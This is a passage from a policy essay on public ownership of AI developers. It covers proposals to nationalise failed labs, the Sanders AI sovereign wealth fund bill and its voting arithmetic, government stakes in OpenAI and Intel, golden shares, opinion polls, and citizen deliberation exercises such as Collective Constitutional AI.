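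Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that public compute moves the danger of capture from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. Lovén also thinks that some remedies fail if a government adopts only one of them. Only those who own chips can make much use of an open model if there is no public compute, and a public computing centre becomes another gatekeeper if it can only distribute access to closed models. Lovén does not test this argument, but Apertus fits it fairly well. A bad decision by the Swiss steering committee does limited harm because anyone with enough chips can take the model and change it.

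### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

Schneier and Sanders, who helped propose a public option in 2024, went further in August 2026 with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models lose value within months and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research into national laboratories under Congress and run their computing as a utility, much like a local water company. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and salaries would follow those of the civil service.

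Investors have not abandoned the AI companies so far, and they bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in November. The plan is still worth preparing in advance, because governments make poor decisions about failing companies when they have only a weekend to decide. It also avoids the main cost of ordinary nationalisation, which is buying the shares, because shares in a failed company are cheap.

The computing half of the plan is harder, because both companies rent nearly all their hardware. A bankruptcy court could release them from contracts they could not afford, but the new laboratories would then need another source of chips. Congress would have to buy data centres as well, or force their owners to lease them at regulated prices.

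The staff could also leave. Lockwood, an engineer who had worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, wrote *A critique of the call for public AI* in 2024 in response to the Vanderbilt paper, but most of his objections apply here. He calls the paper's idea of hiring cheaper, "mission-driven" experts patently absurd. In his view, higher pay wouldn't be enough either, because good people also want a clear mission and a supportive workplace. He adds that AI development can move to another country, unlike a water company's customers.

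Apertus is a partial counterexample to Lockwood's objection. A core team of 17, helped by dozens of other researchers, trained a useful model on public salaries. It is not a frontier model, however, and Lockwood expected public efforts to make "incremental progress at best". His objection is also weaker in the situation that Schneier and Sanders describe, because far fewer employers would be offering millions if the industry had just collapsed. But Google could still pay well out of its advertising income, and it would probably hire the best people first.

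Lockwood himself points to a compromise used in the United States. The Energy Department owns its national laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them, including Oak Ridge, and can pay staff outside the civil service scale. This arrangement distances the laboratories from voters. A contractor also ran the Rocky Flats weapons plant, and neither the government, which owned it, nor the public knew enough about what the contractor was doing.

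A national laboratory could also absorb its rivals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies, starting with a pilot and eventually absorbing the remaining projects. Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or single states. The joint project would give several governments a say, which neither Apertus nor an American laboratory does. But once every other project had joined, people who disliked its decisions would have no other frontier model to use, and a public option is valuable largely because it adds a choice.

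### Does a public model have to match the frontier?

For many purposes, a public model does not need frontier capabilities. Ticino's migration office, for example, needs accurate translation and privacy. Building a public model well behind the frontier can also show that it is practical to respect opt-outs from training data, and the model's builders can tell a parliament which of a company's excuses are true. They may know less about methods that only frontier developers use. Britain's AI Security Institute has learned about those methods by testing private models, so a government can gain some expertise without training a model.

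A weaker model is not a real alternative where the best one has a decisive advantage. A bank cannot defend itself with a two-year-old system against attackers who use the strongest hacking system. A public model, however good, also does not let citizens stop OpenAI from training something dangerous. Even a public laboratory at the frontier would direct only its own work, so limits on private developers would still have to come from law.

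A public model can make such laws easier to enforce. Lindblom's officials hesitated because they needed what business provided. The European Commission would find it easier to remove an American model from the market if hospitals and tax offices could switch to a public one the same day. The public model would have to be good enough for essential services, and there would have to be enough public chips to run it when everyone switched at once. Governments have paid more attention to training models than to having enough chips for such a switch. They could test their readiness by having a few hospitals and tax offices work for a week without private models.

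## Bills and proposals for public shareholding in AI companies

Owning shares in companies such as OpenAI or Google would give a government votes in them, which building its own AI model does not. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the American public half of every large AI company in the country without payment. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent. Half the votes would let the government block any shareholder decision, while 5 per cent would give it about as much say as a large pension fund.

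### What the Sanders bill would do

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, the hardware inside them, advanced robotics or AI services. It defines AI services as developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Because the threshold is based on receipts, not profits, developers that lose money would owe the tax too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* points out that Nvidia, Tesla and Dell would also have to pay. The definition of hardware includes networking equipment for AI data centres, so a maker of network switches could owe half its shares.

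Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would carry half as large a claim on the company. The rule would apply separately to each class of share and override the company's charter and any right of shareholders to vote on new issues. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury, which would keep the public's stake at half.

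Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The separated company could not share directors with a company outside AI or have an owner engaged in any other business. Read literally, the rule on owners would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic. The ban on shared directors would probably make most members of OpenAI's two overlapping boards choose one, which might improve the Foundation's supervision of the company.

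### What half the votes can do

Suppose a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 shares with one vote each. Under the bill, the fund would receive 10 new ten-vote shares and 90 new one-vote shares.

| Holder | Votes before | Share of votes before | Votes after | Share of votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 52.6 per cent | 100 | 26.3 per cent |
| Other investors | 90 | 47.4 per cent | 90 | 23.7 per cent |
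| Public fund | 0 | 0 | 190 | 50 per cent |

After the change, the founder could no longer decide votes alone. If the company had been allowed to pay with 100 ordinary shares, the fund would have owned half the company but held only 34.5 per cent of the votes, the same as the founder.

With half the votes, the fund can block any shareholder motion but cannot be sure of passing one, because the founder and all the other investors can vote together to tie with it, and a tied motion fails. In practice the fund would often win, because many small investors never vote. If a third of the ordinary investors' votes were not cast, the fund would have 54 per cent of the votes that were. That would usually be enough to elect directors, but most changes to a Delaware company's charter need a majority of all votes, cast or not, and the fund would fall just short.

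Using shareholder votes to block decisions would also do little about the ones that worry people most. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the public's representatives would use their votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. But shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. Managers normally decide that, and directors can overrule them. If the fund's representatives filled half the board, they could stop a merger that needed the board's approval, but not a release that managers had already planned, because ordering the managers to wait would take a majority. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release by itself. Congress could give the fund's directors the same power, but the bill does not.

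At Anthropic, the class-by-class rule would give the fund a controlling share identical to the founders', so the founders could no longer outvote everyone else. The fund would also get half of the special stock that Anthropic's trust uses to elect four of the seven directors, so neither the fund nor the trust would have a majority of that stock if they disagreed about whom to elect.

### Where the money would come from

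Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, using share prices of June 2026. The bill lets Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. For a population of about 340 million, that gives

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year, and $350 billion ÷ 340 million = about $1,030 a person.

The payment would be yearly, although Reason calls it monthly in its headline. Reason expects the law to lower the value of the shares, which would make the payment smaller. If their value fell by a third, the payment would be about $690.

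Owning valuable shares would not by itself give the fund cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so the companies would have to pay a total of $700 billion to send $350 billion to the fund. Based on its offer price, Anthropic would have to pay about $55 billion a year, which is most of its revenue, and it has already promised much of that revenue to suppliers.

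The fund could sell shares instead. The bill provides only that no payout "shall require the sale" of shares, which seems to leave the fund free to sell if it chooses, although Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to. If the fund received no dividends and sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from a half to a quarter in about 14 years. Each sale would reduce the public's votes as well as its capital. Congress could also borrow the money, but it can do that without owning any shares.

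The bill would not give anyone a right to a payment. It authorises the spending, but a later law would have to provide the money each year. Congress could spend the money on housing or health care, or leave it in the fund.

Existing private investors would also face a cost when the company sold new shares, which has had less attention. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells new shares for $20 billion to build a data centre. It must give the fund an equal number of shares. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $220 billion, of which the fund owns $110 billion and the new investors $20 billion. The old private owners' stake falls from $100 billion to $90 billion. They break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion, twice its cost.

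If the company borrowed the $20 billion, the fund would bear half of the debt through its shares, and the project would need to be worth only $20 billion. The bill would therefore push AI companies to borrow instead of selling shares, and debt is dangerous for businesses with such uncertain income. Paying engineers in shares would also cost the old owners more, for the same reason. Exempting shares that investors buy at the market price would solve most of this, but the public's stake would then shrink with every sale.

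### How Alaska and Norway do it

The bill's supporters point to public funds that already work. Alaska created its Permanent Fund from oil revenue in 1976 and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, a fall of 70 per cent in three years. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on the state's yearly budget and can be cut even though Alaskans care a great deal about it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was entitled to.

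Norway's fund supports the state budget rather than paying dividends to citizens. Governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of its value a year, which is its expected return after inflation. The central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry and parliament. The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, spread over thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any one of them. It invests only outside Norway, so the government mostly avoids owning shares in companies it regulates.

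Norway's fund and the American fund proposed in the Sanders bill could both sell some assets when others do badly. But the American fund would hold a half stake in each of a few hundred companies at most, nearly all of them dependent on the same technology. Norway built its fund to save money, while the Sanders bill is mainly meant to give the public power over companies. A fund that spread its risk as Norway's does would have very little of that power.

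### Who would vote the public's shares

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, including the chair's, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience of public funds, AI, privacy and national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving.

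Sanders's office calls the lists of candidates bipartisan. The bill requires the two leaders to consult senior committee members of both parties about five of the seats, but the leaders make the final decision. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so Democratic leaders would draw up all the lists, and a Republican president would choose from them.

The commission would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would publish its votes at least every three months, so citizens could see whether it had used their shares to support a merger or a chief executive's pay. Its yearly report on its representatives' work on company boards could leave out confidential company information, which would probably include most of what they knew about an unreleased model.

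Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after he introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the same words in the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. They also overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies.

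The Court left open whether its ruling applies to the Federal Reserve or to offices that have no executive power. The AI commission would make no regulations and prosecute nobody, so its lawyers could argue that it merely invests public money. But it would belong to the Treasury and would use its votes to promote worker welfare and public safety, which seems closer to carrying out government policy than to investing. I expect a court would let the president dismiss the commissioners.

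The limit of four commissioners from one party would then give very little protection. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling effectively ended the similar rule at the Federal Trade Commission. A president who dismissed the other party's members of the AI commission could appoint replacements only from the congressional lists, but he could also leave the seats empty, as Trump did for a time at the Tennessee Valley Authority. If nobody voted the fund's shares, and the company's rules let a meeting go ahead without them, the founder in the example would again have 52.6 per cent of the votes cast.

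Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds, arguing that officials whom the president can dismiss answer to him, and he answers to the people. Under the ruling, voters could use the next presidential election to change how the AI fund votes the public's shares, instead of waiting for seven terms to run out. But the president would also control half the votes in nearly every company whose chatbot voters might ask about him. Hayek's and Friedman's warnings apply much more strongly to that arrangement than to the one Sanders drafted.

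The bill has not become law, and it lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It had no listed cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). If Sanders reintroduces it, the Senate might be able to pass the share tax by a simple majority under its budget rules, but probably not the commission or the forced separations. Trump could veto any of these measures.

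### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. By early June, the Trump administration was reportedly in talks about taking a stake in the company (Chen, 2026). Reports emerged in July that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. He suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund.

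Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that the stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and prevent a public backlash. Chivers also notes that Altman's earlier suggestions of public equity did not include board seats. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion. If 5 per cent of that value were paid out each year, each American would receive about $10 a year.

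That is about a hundredth of what Sanders promises, though a fund with stakes in several companies would pay more. The voting power would also be small. In the hypothetical company above, a holder of 5 per cent could change the result only when the other shareholders were almost evenly divided. Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public the ability to "say no".

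When TIME asked Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. Anthropic has since set up a benefit fund of its own. By early December there was no report of a finished deal with either company.

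### What the government got from Intel

The American government already owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it released grants that Intel had already won in return for 433.3 million shares, which the two sides valued at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. The shares were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The government also has unused warrants to buy more.

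The US government is Intel's largest shareholder, but it has no seat on the board and has promised to vote as the board recommends. It therefore has a large financial stake in Intel but hardly any control over the company's decisions.

Officials had shown considerable control over Intel before they owned any of it. Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, and the company was waiting for most of its grants. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and says that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict.

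A shareholder is suing Intel's directors and the department over the deal. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The government says that the law allowed the deal and that taxpayers have done very well from it. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

Nvidia's recent experience also suggests that officials can press a company without owning its shares. In late November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after letting him go, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House, although the government owned no stake in the company. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Trump then said "maybe I should do it" about taking a stake, but he announced no decision.

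India's government may take a stake in Sarvam, a young Bengaluru company it chose in 2025 to build a model for Indian languages. The government gave Sarvam subsidised computing time, and a stake would let taxpayers share in any profit from that help. A state that supports a company early can ask for shares in return, so it doesn't have to seize them. But it has to choose a company before it knows which will succeed, and it then has a reason to keep supporting a poor choice.

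### Golden shares and purpose trusts

A government that mainly wants a veto can get one without owning half of a company. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a golden share that lets it block the company from moving its headquarters, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants. The terms give these powers to Trump by name, or to someone he chooses, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterward.

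A golden share in an AI developer could cover the release of models above some level of capability, the transfer of a model abroad, or a sale to a foreign buyer. It would cost little but pay the public nothing. It would fill the gap in the Sanders bill, because an official could stop a release without a majority of the board. But the official might stop it for a bad reason. In June 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down French and Portuguese special powers over privatised companies and upheld a Belgian one, under which the government could object only to named decisions, within fixed deadlines and for stated reasons that a court could review. An AI golden share with those limits would be much harder to abuse than the one in U.S. Steel.

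A purpose trust holds shares to pursue a goal rather than to enrich particular people. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to such a trust and the non-voting shares, 98 per cent of the total, to a nonprofit that fights climate change. Anthropic's trust is a related legal form. A legislature could use a purpose trust to keep ministers from controlling AI shares, by writing the trust's purpose into law and letting voters or several elected bodies choose the trustees. The *Slaughter* ruling might also not apply to such a trust if it were truly outside the federal government, but its trustees would then be accountable to the public only to the extent that the law creating the trust required.

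| Plan | Income for the public | Control for the public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of all dividends and gains | Half the votes, with matching board seats | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| OpenAI stake | 5 per cent | Small; no board seats suggested | No deal reported |
| Intel stake | About 10 per cent | Votes pledged to the board | Government holds the shares; lawsuit pending |
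| Indian stake in Sarvam | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | A possibility |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Veto over named decisions | In force |
| Purpose trust | None, unless a separate fund gets the income | Depends on who chooses the trustees | Anthropic has one, without public appointees |
| Alaska's fund | Yearly dividends | Very little | Operating |
| Norway's fund | Part of the state budget | Small votes in thousands of companies | Operating |

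### Is it a tax or a seizure?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, follow the legal scholar Ilya Somin in arguing that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. They write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but the legal problem is real. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to raisin growers it had ordered to hand over part of their crop.

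Sanders's defenders can answer that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. They can also answer that shareholders would keep every share they own, but this is weak because those shares would be worth about half as much. Congress would take less legal risk with a tax set in money that companies could choose to pay in shares. If the federal government had to pay for the shares, half of the industry would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

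The bill's findings justify the transfer by stating that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and must benefit humanity. But only people in the United States would receive the money, and only American politicians would choose the commissioners. Rikap's objection to American nationalisation also applies here.

### The state as owner, customer and regulator

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, shares R Street's fear of favouritism. This objection is strongest against negotiated stakes. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that a deal is not voluntary in the ordinary sense when the government also controls the company's contracts, permits and antitrust cases, and the Intel papers support this. The objection is weaker against the Sanders bill, because every company above the threshold would owe the same share and officials could not choose among them.

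An owner of half of every competitor gains nothing when one company takes customers from another, so it has less reason to want low prices. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every representative has the same goals. Large fund managers such as BlackRock already own shares in most competing technology companies, though far less than half of each. A dissenter who relied on having several independent developers to turn to would also find that the same shareholder owned half of each one.

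The government would be regulating companies it partly owned. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict of interest even for a small stake. Huddleston and DeHaven suggest that an agency might regulate a company leniently to protect the value of the public's shares, or that a purchasing office might favor the company's products. Congress could give regulation to a separate agency, as it did for nuclear power, but the separation would be less secure now that a president can probably dismiss the heads of both the regulator and the body holding the shares.

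Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that a government with votes at AI companies might influence what chatbots tell people or seek access to users' questions. The First Amendment would forbid much of this, but a user could rarely prove it had happened. The Sanders bill has no equivalent of the charters that protect the better public broadcasters, and adding one would answer the objection with little change to the rest of the plan.

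### When voters depend on AI profits

Any safety rule that lowered the value of AI companies by a tenth would cut the payment Sanders proposes by about $100 a person. Voters might accept that for a good reason, but companies would make sure they noticed the cut. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that cause widespread job loss, but this could also lower the payment, because the companies may earn most by selling software that replaces workers. The commission would find it harder to do what he wants as the payment grew.

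Supporters can reply that a state that taxes AI profits also depends on them, as most American households with pension savings already do. They are right, so the problem does not begin with public shareholding. But a yearly payment to everyone creates a broader and more attentive group of beneficiaries than tax revenue in the government's budget does.

Norway has already faced a mild form of this conflict. Its fund has long sold shares in companies that violate its ethical rules. In November 2025 parliament suspended such sales pending a review of the rules, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

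## Opinion surveys and citizen deliberation

In a June 2026 survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported taking half the stock of AI companies for the public. In another poll that summer, only 19 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies. The questions differed, and support for public ownership of AI depends heavily on how a pollster describes it. A few projects have let citizens discuss or write rules for AI systems, almost always without a promise to follow them.

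### Worry about AI

In an October poll, 64 per cent of Americans said artificial intelligence was developing too fast (Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to The National. In a September poll of voters, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*).

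None of these answers shows support for public ownership. Someone who fears AI might want a ban, a stricter regulator or nothing from a government they distrust, while someone who doesn't might still want a share of the profits. The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about both subjects on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). When the question did not name the sponsor of the stock transfer, 81 per cent of people under 30 supported it, compared with 62 per cent of those over 64. Only 34 per cent of the younger group were very concerned that AI systems might escape human control, compared with 56 per cent of the older group. The age groups are small, but the one keenest on public ownership was clearly not the one most afraid of AI.

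### The public, the government and a dividend

Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half of the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and the other half that Bernie Sanders had. Other pollsters asked about ownership by the government instead of the public. The newsletter Opinion Today reports the result of a CNBC poll on federal ownership of companies in general, and Napolitan News Service (2025) asked about government stakes shortly after the Intel deal. A separate Verasight survey, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), asked about a dividend funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres.

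| What the question described | Poll | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' stock for a publicly owned fund, from "a Senator" | Verasight, June 2026, 849 adults | 69% | 31% | Not offered |
| The same, from Bernie Sanders | Verasight, June 2026, 841 adults | 64% | 36% | Not offered |
| The federal government owning a portion of US companies | CNBC, summer 2026, voters | 19% | 49% | 32% |
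| The government taking a significant stake in a private company | Napolitan, August 2025, 1,000 voters | 23% | 56% | About 21% |
| The government's stake in Intel | Napolitan, August 2025, 1,000 voters | 43% | 38% | About 19% |
| A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | Verasight, June 2026, 1,000 adults | 40% ticked it | Not asked | Not asked |

The missing "undecided" option explains only part of the difference between the first and third rows. Leaving out undecided respondents would raise support in the CNBC poll from 19 to only 28 per cent. The rest of the difference could arise because CNBC asked about companies in general, while Verasight asked about AI companies, which many people dislike, or because CNBC named the federal government as the owner. None of these polls tested the effect of naming the government, which would require describing the same AI fund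 as publicly owned to one random group and as government-owned to another.

The difference in wording has already caused confusion. Schena (2026) writes that about seven in ten Americans supported the transfer when asked about "a government-run fund", which is not what Verasight asked. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists wording among the objections to the figure.

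Support for the transfer may also be shallow. Verasight began its fieldwork on the day Sanders introduced his bill, so few respondents can have heard the case against it. Of all respondents, 69 per cent supported the transfer, but 48 per cent did so only "somewhat". Overall support was five points lower when Sanders was named, a difference close to what chance could produce in samples of this size. Among Republicans, support fell from 59 to 48 per cent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

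CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), a much larger survey, tested 79 economic policies by giving people short arguments on both sides before they answered. Of these, 61 had more supporters than opponents, but policies on ownership and governance did significantly worse than those on jobs and training. CSAIP wants to spread the gains from AI widely, so it had no obvious reason to play down support for public ownership.

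Democrats are more supportive of public ownership. The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project commissioned a September poll that asked Democratic voters about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. In *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), it claims that majorities supported public ownership of healthcare, the electrical grid and the railways. For AI, it says only that supporters far outnumbered opponents.

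The dividend figure is not comparable with the others, because respondents could tick any of seven policies and leaving one unticked does not mean opposing it. The dividend was still the most popular of the seven, slightly ahead of free retraining at 37 per cent. But a dividend gives people income without control, and Verasight's stock question didn't separate the two, because it didn't specify who would vote the public's shares. Someone who answered yes might have wanted a yearly cheque, a veto over layoffs, or both.

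### Regulation and trust

Regulation without public ownership is popular under almost every question wording. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours strict safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Sixty-five per cent preferred a compulsory government review of advanced models, while 22 per cent preferred a voluntary one. Sixty-two per cent wanted the government to lead on safety standards, and 24 per cent wanted companies to lead.

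In AIPI's polling, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful systems depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was compulsory safety measures. Many people probably simply chose the more cautious option in the first question and the more moderate one in the second. Support for public ownership might rise or fall just as much if pollsters set it against strict regulation instead of asking about it alone.

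People can prefer the government to the companies without trusting it much. In Verasight's June survey, 49 per cent thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 15 per cent chose the companies and 35 per cent were unsure. Democrats were as willing as Republicans to give the government the final say, although Donald Trump was then president. When asked whom they trusted more to judge a particular Anthropic model, most people said they didn't know enough about it, while 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

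Americans were less willing to let officials force a company to cooperate. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken on 25 February, the day after Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Forty-seven per cent called penalising the company government overreach, while 29 per cent called it necessary for national security. Forty-five per cent opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, and 35 per cent supported it. Perhaps many Americans want the government to be able to stop a dangerous product but not to make a company supply one it has refused to build, though this is only a guess because the two polls asked about different subjects.

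Other polls point to distrust of both government and technology companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2026, 52 per cent of voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent named big government. In 2019, 58 per cent had named big government and 35 per cent Big Tech. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 54 per cent gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51 per cent gave the federal government the same.

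In a Blue Rose Research poll published by the environmental campaign group Climate Power (2026), 69 per cent agreed that a few private technology companies should not decide alone how AI is developed and used. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses another Blue Rose report on AI as a Democratic Party messaging document, because it tested which arguments win votes for Democrats. That is a reason to be careful with Blue Rose's wording. But ITIF, a think tank with funding from technology companies, has interests of its own. AIPI's result on who should set safety standards is also consistent with the Blue Rose finding.

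### Citizens write rules for a chatbot

A poll records opinions that people may have formed in seconds. In citizen deliberation, organizers give participants time, information and other people's arguments, and sometimes ask them to write the proposals themselves.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. The company's staff had chosen the existing list. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people can submit statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped voters with similar opinions, and the researchers turned statements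 that had support across the groups into principles.

About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The researchers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. But the method left out statements on which the groups disagreed, which concern the questions that most need a democratic decision.

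Anthropic had no duty to use the result. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the much longer constitution the company published in January 2026.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out "democratic inputs" to AI. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto from a group that promotes participatory democracy, notes that these experiments never became binding. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for how models should behave with the views of about 1,000 people around the world. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, put off others and rejected the rest. The organisers of other exercises were equally free to decide which results to act on.

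| Exercise | Participants | Method | Result | Duty to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning Alignment Institute, with an OpenAI grant, 2023 | 500 Americans, a representative sample | Described the values a chatbot should follow on subjects such as abortion, then judged which values were wiser | 89 per cent felt the process represented them well | None |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 people, sampled in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Small-group video discussions and questions to experts, with surveys before and after | Most accepted human-like chatbots if users know what they are talking to | None |
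| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, early 2024 | 60 residents, drawn by lot | Three weekends of discussion with experts | Recommendations for EU policy on AI | None |
| Forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft and other companies, November 2025 | About 500 people, sampled in the United States and India | Small-group discussions, with surveys before and after | Support for agents in low-risk tasks, more caution over medical and financial ones | None |

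The companies also chose the subjects. They asked how a chatbot or an agent should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one, how quickly to build it or who should own it. Belgium's government chose a broader subject, but the panel met after EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act.

### From advice to binding rules

As the republican argument implies, an owner who can ignore a consultation has not given up control. People whose suggestions OpenAI rejected in 2025 could not appeal to anyone. Better sampling or longer discussions would not change this, because the owner could still ignore the results.

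Public owners and governments can ignore citizens too. The Tennessee Valley Authority consults its invited working group and then makes its own plan. The recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate were not binding, although One Project writes that they were. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

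In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia had 160 randomly selected citizens design a new voting system. The government had promised to put whatever they recommended to a referendum, so it could not pick out the parts it liked. The following year 57.7 per cent of voters supported the plan, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. A legislature could give a citizens' panel similar power over AI, for example to decide which tests a model must pass before release. A court could enforce the panel's rules against private and public developers alike.

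One Project wants binding panels of this kind, but it also wants the public to hold "a governing share" in large AI companies. It argues that American broadcasters once had to serve the public in return for their licences, and that industry lobbying gradually weakened those duties. Lobbying could also persuade a later legislature to sell the public's shares. But if a panel could instruct whoever held a majority of shareholder votes, it could choose what a company develops, as well as what it may not sell.

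Panels also have weaknesses that elections do not. One Project points out that people chosen by lot have no donors to please, but voters can't remove them, and whoever sets the question and picks the experts has considerable influence over the answer. If a panel's decisions were binding, the law would have to specify when a new panel could change them.

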